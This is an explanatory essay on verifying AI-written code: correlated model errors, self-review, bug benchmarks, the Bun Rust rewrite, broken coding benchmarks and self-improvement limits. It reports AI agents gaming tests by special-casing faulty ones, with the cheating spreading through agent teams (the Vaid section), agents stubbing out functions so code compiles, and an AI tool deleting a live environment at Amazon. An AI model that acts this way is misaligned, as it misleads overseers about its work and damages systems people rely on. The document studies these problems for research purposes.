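Knight and Leveson did not dispute that voting can help. If three versions fail independently, each with probability p, the chance that at least two fail together is about 3p², since there are three possible pairs. The average p in their experiment was 0.0007, or 700 failures per million inputs, which would give a group of three about 1.5 failures per million. The average group actually failed about 40 times per million. Voting therefore reduced failures by a factor of about 17, which is useful but far less than the factor of almost 500 that independence would have given.

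Shared errors also limit how much additional reviewers help. Suppose a program has 1,000 faults and each reviewer misses 100 of them. If the reviewers err independently, two of them together miss about 10 faults and three miss about one. Now suppose instead that every reviewer misses the same 50 faults because of a shared misconception, and each misses another 50 at random. Two reviewers together then miss about 53 faults, and three or even a hundred miss about 50.

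### Do AI systems make the same mistakes?

Writing 27 versions of a program used to be expensive, but AI agents can now do it cheaply. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to five agent systems running 23 models, and asked for versions in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed all 200 tests. When these 48 versions were run on a million inputs, 27 never failed. If the 48 had failed independently, about 115 shared failures would have been expected, but there were 429.

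One very unreliable version, which failed 10,469 times, accounts for most of the 115, so the excess looks smaller than the tenfold one among the students. Among the Pascal versions alone, there were 419 shared failures, when fewer than three would be expected if they failed independently.

Nearly all the shared failures involved two conditions about circles. Many versions decided whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius by calculating the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger than necessary. The points (0, 0), (5, 0.1) and (10, 0) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through them has a radius of about 125. Changing the agent or the programming language did not reliably prevent this mistake.

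Ron and colleagues still concluded that voting is useful, because it reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. That is a bit generous, since more than half of the 387 comes from the one terrible version, which two correct versions can easily outvote. About 68% of all possible groups of three had no failures, compared with 56% of single versions, but most of those failure-free groups contained at least two versions that never failed on their own. Voting protected well against an unusually bad program but much less against the shared mistake about circles. The specification has also been public since the 1980s, so solutions to it may have been in some of the models' training data.

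*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a larger experiment, in which 12 models wrote programs for 224 contest problems. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, that share was only 24%. Telling a model to be unconventional hardly helped. The programs also failed together more often on extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed, where comparing programs would be most valuable.

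Models also tend to agree on wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one collection of results and 60% in another, about twice the rate expected by chance or more. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 70% of the time and erred independently, the majority would be right about 95% of the time. At least one of the 15 models chose the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but voting did not always select it.

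It is unclear whether better models will give more independent opinions. The 2025 study found that accurate models were more likely to share wrong answers, but Nogueira and colleagues found that strong models' programs failed in more distinctive ways. These results don't flatly contradict each other, because the 2025 study compared the answers two models gave when both were wrong, while Nogueira and colleagues checked whether two programs failed on the same inputs.

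A different model can still find faults that the first one missed. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes a bug in the operating system OpenBSD that Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced in all three runs and GPT-5.4 missed every time. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) recommends using one model to find security faults and another to validate them, because different models find different faults. This is sensible, but multiplying the two models' error rates together would not reliably estimate how often both are wrong, because their errors may not be independent.

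### When a model checks its own work

A model reviewing its own code is the least independent reviewer possible. In Vagabond Research's *The Bug That Shipped*, five models wrote code for tasks with well-known ways to fail in production, then reviewed it. Over 3,000 trials, they caught the serious failure 13% of the time. When asked what could break in production, they caught it every time.

One task was a program that repeats a failed request after one second, then two, then four. If a server goes down and a thousand clients all follow this schedule, they retry at the same times and overwhelm it again. Adding a random delay prevents this. The models called their code sound, but when asked what would happen if a thousand clients did this at once, they explained the problem and the remedy. The experiment comes from a personal newsletter, and the question strongly hints at the answer. Still,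 the result suggests that the models had the necessary knowledge and failed to use it.

@IT's *「仕様書がない」のにテストをどう作る？* describes a related weakness in tests that a model derives from existing code, in the case of companies replacing old business systems that lack an accurate specification. If a company asks an AI system for tests that reproduce the old program's behaviour, the tests will include the program's faults as expected behaviour. If it asks the same system for inputs that might overflow a field, the system can find those faults. The article recommends making these separate tasks, because a team under time pressure may drop the search for faults, and nobody will notice as long as the team delivers the tests on schedule.

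### Anthropic's 21 known bugs

It is easy to ask the right question when you already know the answer. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes an experiment that compared AI systems with and without this help on logic bugs, in which a program breaks a rule that its developers often never wrote down. Such a program may not crash, so ordinary fuzzing, which looks for crashes, can miss the bug.

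Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* describes how researchers tested Claude Mythos 5 on 21 bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026. Nine were in the database SQLite, eight in an image library and four in two compression libraries. Claude received the source code from before each repair and had to submit inputs that would trigger the bug. The researchers ran each input through the old and repaired versions and counted the bug as found if the outputs differed. Because the repaired version served as an oracle, nobody had to judge Claude's explanations.

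In the blind trials, Claude had only the code. In the informed trials, it also had the rule that the bug broke. For an image library, the rule might be that a picture comes out the same whether the program reads the file all at once or in pieces. Claude had three runs per bug with each method and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run.

| Method | Bugs found blind | Bugs found when given the rule |
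|---|---|---|
| Code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proof | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with AI assistance | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution driven by AI | 0 | 2 |

An informal proof is an argument, made without a proof checker, that the code is correct. A step that fails can point to a bug. Symbolic execution treats the inputs as unknowns, as in algebra, and works out which values lead down each path through the program. In the informed trials of symbolic execution, Claude noticed 13 bugs just by reading the code, but the tool confirmed only two.

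Claude found nearly every violation when it was given the rule, but without the rule it missed 10 of the 21 bugs by code review and 13 by informal proof. Knowing what to check was a large part of the difficulty for these bugs, which is good evidence that a written specification makes faults much easier to find. But the informed trials were easier than working from a real specification, because each rule came from a known bug and so Claude knew roughly where to look. A full specification of SQLite would contain a great many rules, and Claude would have to check every one, even though the program obeys nearly all of them.

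AI systems are also getting better at working out the rules for themselves. In blind code review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five, Mythos 5 found 11 and Mythos 5.2 found 15. A model can learn to infer what a program's authors intended from the many clues in the source code, including names, comments and the way other parts of the program use a function. These clues won't reveal a requirement that the authors never knew about.

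The newer models might have remembered the bugs rather than found them, since all 21 were public. To check, the researchers asked each model about the bugs without showing it the code. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 recalled none. Opus 5 and later models recalled 8 to 10 of the 10 bugs disclosed by the end of 2024, but at most 1 of the 11 disclosed after that.

Nine of the 21 bugs were not recognised by any model. In code review, Sonnet 4.5 found none of these nine, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five, so memory cannot explain all of the improvement. Mythos 5.2 found ten of the other 12. Memory may have helped, but those 12 were probably also easier, because Opus 4.5 found four of them without recalling any.

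### The trouble with known bugs

With only 21 bugs, luck matters a lot. A reviewer that misses one such bug in eight on average would still have about a 6% chance of finding all 21. The difference between 11 and 15 could be partly chance, although the rise from one to 15 could hardly be. The researchers counted a bug as found if any of three runs found it, so a single run would typically find fewer.

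Other people had already found these bugs, so the benchmark contains none that everyone has missed. In *Finding Bugs*, the programmer matklad (2026) acknowledges this problem. After somebody's fuzzer missed a bug in a text-search library, matklad wrote one that found it, but called this very weak evidence for fuzzing because it was already clear exactly which bug to look for. Before finding that bug, the new fuzzer found a different one in the same version, which matklad considered somewhat better evidence.

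Anthropic also has better evidence of this kind. The benchmark runs found 316 other bugs in the old versions, 127 of them apparently new to the maintainers. In separate work, the same methods found a flaw that could let a chip run unverified firmware and another that could give a macOS user full control of the computer. They also found over 100 bugs in Linux's eBPF verifier, which is supposed to keep unsafe programs out of the operating system's core, and several dozen in the Rust compiler's type checks. Many programmers rely on these two checkers, so faults in them can undermine a lot of other software.

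Researchers can get a larger sample by planting faults. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the results also give an estimate of how many real faults remain. For example, a reviewer who finds 80 of 100 planted faults and 40 real ones has found about 80% of the real faults, which leaves about ten. But people can plant only the faults they can think of, such as a reversed sign or a wrong limit, so planted faults can't include the omission of a requirement that nobody has thought of.

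A benchmark that consists entirely of faulty programs also cannot measure how often a reviewer reports faults in correct ones. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* cites independent researchers who found that AI systems able to detect nearly every real bug also report plausible but nonexistent bugs in code that is already fixed. The Decoder describes a test with a harmless program that looks dangerous because it seems to put a user's input into a database query, when it actually discards the input first. Of 13 Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 clearly got this right and two others were borderline. Every false alarm takes somebody's time, and the number of false alarms cannot be worked out from the number of bugs found.

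### Cheating in teams of agents

Knight and Leveson told their students not to discuss the project. AI agents in a team often read one another's work, so their mistakes can be even less independent than the students' were. Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents.

Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. For example, a test for an addition program might expect 2 + 2 to equal 5. An honest agent would submit a correct program that fails the test, or report that the test is wrong. A cheating agent would break the instructions by adding a line that returns 5 for 2 + 2. An automatic check labelled a program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests.

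Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of submissions, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison may exaggerate the effect, because some problems lead to more cheating than others, and agents working on them were more likely both to see a cheat and to write one. The effect was still very large when Vaid decided what each agent saw. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for the same model and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1.

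Even without a teammate, 30 of 68 agents cheated when told that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 resisted the temptation and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. That is encouraging, but Vaid also mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, even though it was the same model as the agents whose work it judged. A model can therefore review its own kind of work well, at least when the violation is as plain as a special case for one test. But of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always labelled "rejected", 59 cheated anyway. If the reviewer had judged their work equally well, almost none of these cheats would have got through, and the main harm would have been wasted work. A team that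 relied on the tests alone would have accepted them all.

The timing of a warning matters when teams of agents check their own work. Before the system had accepted a cheat, one message from an honest agent reduced the number of cheaters from 54 of 84 to 18. In another experiment, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning when the record labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when there was no label. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, which the agents cannot write special cases for. But hidden tests can also be faulty, and would then reject honest work.

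Starting a new agent for each task may be another simple precaution. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents that continued in the same conversation cheated on their next problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the old one's notes, the rate was 39%.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every problem had a faulty test, so these percentages don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary projects. But ordinary projects do have faulty tests, and when agents share a record, one agent's way around such a test can spread to the whole team.

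## Field evidence: AI rewrites, review backlogs and outages

In 2026, AI agents took days to write whole programs that would have taken a human team months or years. The fastest projects had a good oracle from the start, such as an older program that did the same job or a large set of tests. Without one, people still had to judge the AI's work, and there was much more of it.

### A C compiler in two weeks

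*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler from scratch in two weeks, for just under $20,000 in AI fees. The compiler has about 100,000 lines, can compile the Linux kernel for three kinds of processor, and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, put most of his effort into the tests and the feedback the agents got from them. He found that the tests had to be nearly perfect, or Claude would solve the wrong problem. Existing test suites worked well for a team of agents, since each agent could take a different failing test.

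This stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel, which is one huge task. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by using GCC, a long-established compiler, as an oracle. For each trial, a script compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in that selection. If it failed, the script switched some of the selected files back to GCC to narrow the search. Switching half of the suspects each time would find one bad file among 1,000 in about ten trials. Each agent could then work on a different bug. Some failures appeared only when Claude's compiler had compiled both files in a particular pair, so finding them took a further search.

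The compiler still has serious gaps. It cannot compile every project, and its output is less efficient than GCC's even with GCC's optimisations off. One piece of code for starting Linux on x86 processors must fit into 32 kilobytes, but the version from Claude's compiler exceeds 60, so GCC compiles that piece instead. Late in the project, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked. Carlini added automatic tests of every change but could not get Claude to remove all the limitations.

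The test suites alone would have given too optimistic a picture. Claude Opus 4.5 had earlier written a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) summarises Chris Lattner's review of the newer compiler. Lattner, who created the widely used compiler tools LLVM and Clang, was generally impressed, and argued that design and stewardship become more important as AI automates coding.

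### Moving Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, originally wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves. Mistakes in releasing memory kept causing leaks and crashes, and Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimated that three engineers would have needed about a year to translate the 535,496 lines by hand, and said that they never would have done it.

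In May 2026, agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5 rewrote Bun's Zig code in 11 days, with Sumner supervising. The AI work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices, or 31 cents per line of Zig. The proofs for Microsoft's SymCrypt cost a few dollars per line, roughly ten times as much. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the project looking good.

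Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript, so they could run on either version. On Linux, the 60,624 tests made about 1.4 million checks. The agents first translated every file, then fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, then worked through the failing tests. In the first full run 972 test files failed, and two days later the number was down to 23. Sumner confirmed that no tests were being skipped, and adopted the new version once all the tests passed on six combinations of operating system and processor.

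Two other copies of Claude reviewed each change before the tests ran. They saw the change but not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong. In one case, the new code gave a block of memory to a library that needed it until a connection closed. Rust would have freed the block immediately, and the library would then have used it and freed it again. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer noticed the problem.

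The agents also took shortcuts. When Sumner asked them to get every part of Bun to compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty ones. Empty functions compile, so a successful compile was poor evidence that the code worked. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and a few hours later the agents had stopped doing this.

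Nobody read all of the million or so new lines before Sumner adopted them. He compared much of the code with the Zig original and checked that the AI reviewers were catching real differences. He relied on those reviewers and the tests to check the rest.

### Faults that the tests missed

By July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the translation had introduced, all of which the team had fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In simplified form, one of them was:

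```
Zig:   assert(add_file(f) == expected)
Rust:  debug_assert!(add_file(f) == expected)
```

The Zig line adds a file to a list and checks the result. Rust runs the second line only in the version developers use for debugging. In the version for users, the compiler removes the whole line, so the program never adds the file. This broke a feature that updates a web page while a programmer edits it, although the feature worked in the debugging version.

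Another fault, like the midpoint fault in binary search, involved a size limit. Claude had used 64 as a temporary value where the original program had 2,048. This cut the number of long filenames that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects had more than that.

A test can also fail because the new program is better. One of Bun's tests required an error when the program read data nested 25,000 levels deep, because the old version did not set aside enough memory to read it. The Rust version needed less memory and read the data successfully, so it failed the test.

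The tests had also missed many faults in the Zig version. Sumner counted 128 bugs in the last Zig release that the Rust version fixes. One of them leaked about 3 megabytes of memory each time Bun built a project. After 2,000 builds, the Zig version was using 6,745 megabytes, compared with 609 for the Rust version.

More faults appeared in version 1.4.0, the first official Rust release. In September, *Bun v1.4.1* (Sumner, 2026) listed at least 15 things that had worked before 1.4.0 and were fixed in the new update. For example, web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less timed out too early, and some downloads could lose their last part. But Bun's announcement of version 1.4 also lists many new features, rewritten networking code and a change in how the program manages memory, so the translation to Rust may have caused only some of these faults.

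The Rust version has worked well in real use so far. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code switched to it in June, and Sumner wrote that "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) found an unreleased version of Bun in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports Sumner's account of the switch. Prisma, which makes database tools, found that the Rust version behaved better than the old one under the conditions it cared about. It also warned that the "unsafe" code, where Rust's compiler cannot enforce all its rules about memory, still needs auditing. This code makes up about 4% of the new code.

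The Bun rewrite was close to an ideal case for verification, because the new program had to do what the old one did and the tests already existed. Most programming work is meant to change what a program does, so it has no such ready-made way to check the result.

### When the tests are wrong

For two years, AI companies measured progress on such work with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. In each problem, an AI system gets the code and a real report of a fault or missing feature, and has to make a change that passes hidden tests. Some of these tests come from the developers' solution, and others check that the change hasn't broken anything else. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after three engineers independently reviewed each problem.

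In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One problem's tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so correct solutions that used a different name failed. Another problem's description mentioned only one of the three faults its tests covered.

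Those 82 flawed problems make up about 16% of the whole set, and the other 362 may contain more. Epoch AI, a research group, had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% were flawed. If the 82 were impossible to solve fairly, the highest score a model could earn honestly would be about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so further gains would have been weak evidence of greater ability.

Some of the score also came from memorized solutions. The problems and their solutions are public, and OpenAI found that every leading model it tested had been trained on some of them. GPT-5.2 reproduced the developers' fix for one problem from a fragment of its description.

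OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the set's 731 public tasks were broken. An AI-assisted review found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some tests were so weak that an incomplete solution could pass. To pass others, a model would have had to guess or remember a requirement it hadn't been given.

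*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that 15% to 24% of the benchmark's tasks were unsolvable. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' history.

Developers wrote these tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion, not to decide whether any possible solution was right, which is much harder. AI can help here as well, and OpenAI noted that its agents made it practical to inspect hundreds of tasks in depth. But it took years of use and several rounds of expert review to learn how unreliable two of the field's main oracles were.

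### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Maintainers, the people responsible for a project's code, may reject a change even if it passes every test. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured how often this happens. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 changes written by AI, 265 of which had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

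The maintainers would have rejected about half of the models' changes that passed, even after METR allowed for the maintainers' own inconsistency. To measure that inconsistency, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a rate of 34% got an adjusted score of 50%.

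Sometimes the maintainers objected only to the code's style. In other cases the change did not fix the problem, or it broke something that the tests did not cover. The share of rejections for style matters for the bottleneck because an AI system can probably learn a project's style from its existing code. Faults that the tests miss are harder to fix because somebody has to notice them first.

The study probably makes AI look worse than it would be in practice. Each model had one attempt, while a human programmer would normally get comments and try again. The newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was released in September 2025. But METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the AI, and told them the changes had passed an automatic check.

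METR also checked for the opposite mistake and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a valid change for only one of 27 problems. OpenAI had picked problems that its model kept failing, which may explain why its audit seems to conflict with this result. METR's sample is also small enough that the true rate could be nearly 20%.

Some newer benchmarks are designed to measure what maintainers want. In October 2026, Cognition, a company that makes AI programming agents, released FrontierCode 2.0, which grades a change on whether a maintainer would merge it. In Anthropic's comparison a month later, the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 49.1%. That is well below the scores on older benchmarks, but the tasks are different, so the stricter standard may not explain the whole gap. The score also doesn't mean that maintainers would refuse half of the changes AI writes in everyday work.

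The 68% figure weakens the case for treating human review as the final standard. Experienced reviewers who knew their projects well rejected a third of the changes those projects had accepted. They still rated about 85% of those changes as at least four-fifths of the way to being acceptable, which means much of the disagreement was about finishing touches.

### More changes than people can read

Reviewers also have more to read. Developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, merged an average of 43.2 million pull requests a month in 2025, 23% more than a year earlier, according to the company's annual Octoverse report. A pull request is a proposed change that others can review before it becomes part of the program. The figure includes changes written with and without AI, so it doesn't show whether AI caused the increase.

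Faros AI, which sells software for measuring programming teams, reported in 2025 that developers on teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests. Reviews on those teams took 91% longer, and bugs per developer rose by 9%.

If each developer merges 98% more changes and causes 9% more bugs, bugs per change have fallen by about 45%, but users still meet more bugs in total. The average change was much larger on the teams that used AI heavily, which could explain some of the extra review time. Teams that take up AI early may also differ from other teams in ways unrelated to AI.

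Surveys suggest that many developers do not check AI-written code thoroughly. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, published a survey of more than 1,100 developers in January 2026. It found that 96% did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before adding it to a project. Sonar benefits if companies worry about this gap, and the other 52% may check most of the time or rely on a colleague's later review. Still, developers under pressure to deliver probably do not read every line of code they did not write.

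*Beyond Code* (Burns, Elbaum and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report for the Computing Research Association, reached the stronger conclusion that AI now produces code faster than people can audit it and that traditional measures of quality have become obsolete. This is expert judgement, and the measurements so far support only the first claim. Like Kleppmann, Burns, Elbaum and colleagues expect the main difficulty to move to deciding what a program should do.

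If people were the bottleneck, we would expect reviews to take longer. But a company can avoid the delay by reviewing less carefully, which leads to faults later, or by letting tests and AI reviewers handle most of the work, as Sumner did. A count of pull requests can't distinguish between these two responses.

### Amazon's outages

Two sets of incidents at Amazon became the best-known examples of AI-written changes causing failures, though Amazon disputes much of the story. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that one of Amazon's cloud services had been interrupted for 13 hours the previous December. According to the newspaper's sources, engineers had let Amazon's AI programming tool, Kiro, make changes, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on.

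Amazon replied that this was "user error, not AI error". It said that an engineer had broader permissions than intended and that the same thing could have happened with any other tool or by hand. The interruption affected a single service, which customers use to track their spending, in part of mainland China. Amazon then required a second person's review for access to live systems.

Both accounts can be true. A person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, but might have been less likely to see that as a solution. The new rule is a sensible precaution whoever was at fault, and it adds work for human reviewers.

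In March 2026, the Financial Times reported on an internal note about a series of failures in Amazon's online shop, which had recently been down for about six hours. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the things the incidents had in common. The newspaper also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague's approval for such changes. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that AI-written code had caused none of them.

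Outsiders cannot tell whether AI made Amazon's changes riskier without knowing how many changes the company made and how many involved AI. If AI helps with 80% of a company's changes, and those changes are as safe as the rest, then AI-assisted changes will cause about 80% of the outages that result from changes. If the company also makes twice as many changes as before, it will have about twice as many of these outages, even though the code is no worse. Showing that AI makes changes riskier would require comparing the failure rates of AI-assisted changes and other changes of similar size and difficulty.

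It is also unclear how much human approval helps. A senior engineer can spot a command that deletes a live system, but the maintainers in METR's study often disagreed with their projects' earlier decisions about changes of only about 17 lines. Limits on what a tool may do are more dependable against destructive commands because they work even if the reviewer is tired.

### Finding faults faster than people fix them

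AI can also create a backlog by finding possible faults faster than people can review and fix them. Anthropic uses Claude to look for security faults in widely used open-source software. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities. Outside reviewers had examined 1,900 of them, about 8%, and the projects had fixed 97, or 0.4% of the total.

These percentages exaggerate the backlog of real faults. Anthropic (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced, before anyone has assessed it. Some candidates are false alarms, some are duplicates, and some are real faults that the maintainers decide not to fix. Anthropic includes the last two groups in the share of reviewed candidates it counts as real, so multiplying that share by 23,019 does not give the number of repairs needed.

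When Anthropic updated its figures on 2 November 2026, the total number of faults reported to maintainers was lower than a month earlier. The company had found that many of its reports duplicated earlier ones, and it stopped counting the duplicates. It also removed some reports that it had withdrawn. The number of reports that maintainers had acknowledged and the number that Anthropic had sent them directly also fell.

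Several steps delay a fix. Outside security firms assess many of the candidates and help notify the projects. Maintainers then have to understand the report, write or accept a repair, and release it. Anthropic considers how many reports a project already has when deciding whom to contact, so it partly controls how fast the number of fixes can grow. The 97 fixes therefore do not measure how quickly maintainers could work if they had every report at once.

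More money would help with the first stage. At an hour each, the 21,119 candidates that nobody outside had reviewed by May would take one person about ten and a half years of full-time work, or a team of 20 about six months. A large AI company could easily afford that, although people with the right skills may be scarce. The later stages are harder to speed up, because a project may have only a few people who know its code well enough to approve a repair, and some of them are volunteers.

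AI can write many of the repairs. At Bun, a fuzzer tests the parts of the program that read files and sends any fault to Claude, which reproduces it and proposes a fix. A person then reviews the fix. By July, 100 billion test runs had led to about 15 such proposals, which a small team can handle. Bun's developers work on one program that they know well, and a crash is clear evidence of a fault. A maintainer who receives a stranger's long report about a possible security fault must first establish whether the fault is real.

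## AI that improves AI: does testing each version limit the pace?

Just as a maintainer has to establish whether a reported fault is real, a system that improves itself has to establish whether a new version is really better. Arbon expected this check to determine the pace of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems produce better AI systems, which then do the same. By late 2026 AI systems were doing a good deal of AI research, so we can compare his prediction with measurements.

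### Arbon's premises

Arbon assumed that a machine progresses by producing new versions of itself, that it must verify that each version is better than the last, and that recognising intelligence takes intelligence. If all three assumptions are true, a machine stops progressing once its successors become too clever for it to judge.

To support his point about recognising intelligence, Arbon imagined different readers in the Library of Babel. A monkey would see no difference between the books, and somebody from the second century would take a book on Newtonian mechanics for gibberish. But the second-century reader could test the book without understanding it. Astronomers of that time, such as Ptolemy, measured the positions of the planets, so if the book included a table of future positions, they could wait and see whether it was more accurate than their own tables. A weak chess player can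 also find out which of two programs is stronger by having them play each other. Arbon's premise is more plausible for work whose results take decades to appear or never become clear.

A machine also doesn't need to judge every version correctly to keep improving. Suppose half of all proposed changes make a system 1% better, the other half make it 1% worse, and a test is right only 60% of the time. Out of 100 changes, the test accepts 30 good ones and 20 bad ones, for a net gain of ten. A perfect test would accept all 50 good ones and no bad ones, so the system improves about five times more slowly with the weaker test.

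The result is very different if good proposals are rare. If only one change in ten is an improvement, the same test accepts 6 good changes and 36 bad ones, and the system gets worse. The test would have to be right more than 90% of the time for the system to improve. The accuracy a self-improving system needs therefore depends on the quality of its proposals, and a more capable system might both make better proposals and test them more accurately.

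### The regress

A participant in an early online debate about self-improving AI raised a harder problem. If the purpose of version N+1 is to build version N+2, then testing N+1 means having it build N+2. But N+2 is good only if it can build a good N+3, and so on, so the test never ends.

Others replied that abilities tend to go together. Version N can test N+1 on programming jobs that are hard for N to do but easy for it to check. If N+1 does them well, it will probably be good at building N+2 too. Employers make the same assumption when they hire a manager who will later hire other people.

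This reply avoids an endless test by assuming that one ability predicts another. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) mentions the philosopher David Chalmers's worry that this assumption might fail, because the abilities people want to increase might not correlate with the ability to design better software. Such a failure seems unlikely for AI systems that write programs, since designing AI partly consists of writing programs. It is less clear whether the assumption holds for the rest of research, such as choosing which question to work on.

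### Yampolskiy's list of limits

Yampolskiy collected many other arguments against recursive self-improvement, which he described in 2015 as purely theoretical. Ordinary self-improvement soon stops producing gains. A program that makes other programs faster can be applied to its own code, but he suggested that it might gain 20% in speed the first time, 3% the second time and eventually nothing. Recursive self-improvement would have to keep finding new methods to avoid this.

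In one of several arguments about testing, Yampolskiy wrote that no change is strictly an improvement, because a gain in one area always comes with a loss in another. This is too strong, since a change that produces the same results in half the time is simply better. But for most changes to a general-purpose system, somebody must decide how much each ability is worth. If one version is better at chess and another at poker, tests can measure both abilities but can't settle which matters more.

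He also worried that small faults would accumulate. A fault that does no harm now is hard to detect, so it passes into the next version, where later faults can add to it. Eventually the accumulated faults might damage the part of the system that evaluates new versions, and the system would then start approving bad ones. Evaluating every version with separate software that the system cannot change would help, though that software can have faults too.

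Another argument relies on Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove that everything it proves is true. Suppose version N accepts a successor only if it can prove that all the successor's reasoning will be sound. If the successor uses the same axioms, N cannot prove this. N could accept a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation could prove less than the one before. This is a serious problem for a machine that requires such proofs, but the companies that train language models don't require them and compare the models' results instead.

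The computer scientist Matt Mahoney tried to prove a limit on how much a self-improving program can learn. The first version and the number one million are enough to describe the program's millionth version. That number takes only about 20 binary digits to write, so by this measure a million rounds of self-improvement add almost no information. The argument is correct for a program that is sealed off from the world, but an AI system that runs experiments takes in new information from every result. Even a sealed program can become much faster, and Mahoney's measure does not include speed.

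Yampolskiy also offered a proof that self-improvement is impossible, but it counts any ability a program could gain as one the program already has. The proof starts with a program that cannot solve a certain problem. If the program could rewrite itself into one that solves the problem, the rewriting would be part of its solution, so it could solve the problem after all. By the same reasoning, nobody could learn to read, because a person able to learn it could already read.

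### A machine that changes only after a proof

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a self-improving program that would fully meet Arbon's standard. Its axioms describe its hardware, its code, its information about its surroundings, and a goal, such as collecting as much reward as possible over its lifetime. While one part of the program works on its ordinary tasks, another part searches for a new version of the code and a proof that switching to it now will bring more expected reward than continuing to search. The machine switches as soon as it finds such a proof.

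In principle, this also ends the regress. The proof covers all future reward, including what later versions will collect, so it already accounts for how well N+1 will build N+2. The machine can also rewrite the part that searches for proofs, as long as it first proves that the rewrite is worthwhile.

Yampolskiy described this kind of search as theoretically optimal but not feasible in practice. In 2026 AI made proofs about programs much easier to produce, but those proofs require a precise statement of what the program must do. Nobody has a comparable statement of what makes a language model better at research, so nobody can prove that a new version is better at it. Proofs are better suited to a narrower kind of self-improvement, replacing a piece of code with a faster one that must give exactly the same results.

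### Scores instead of proofs

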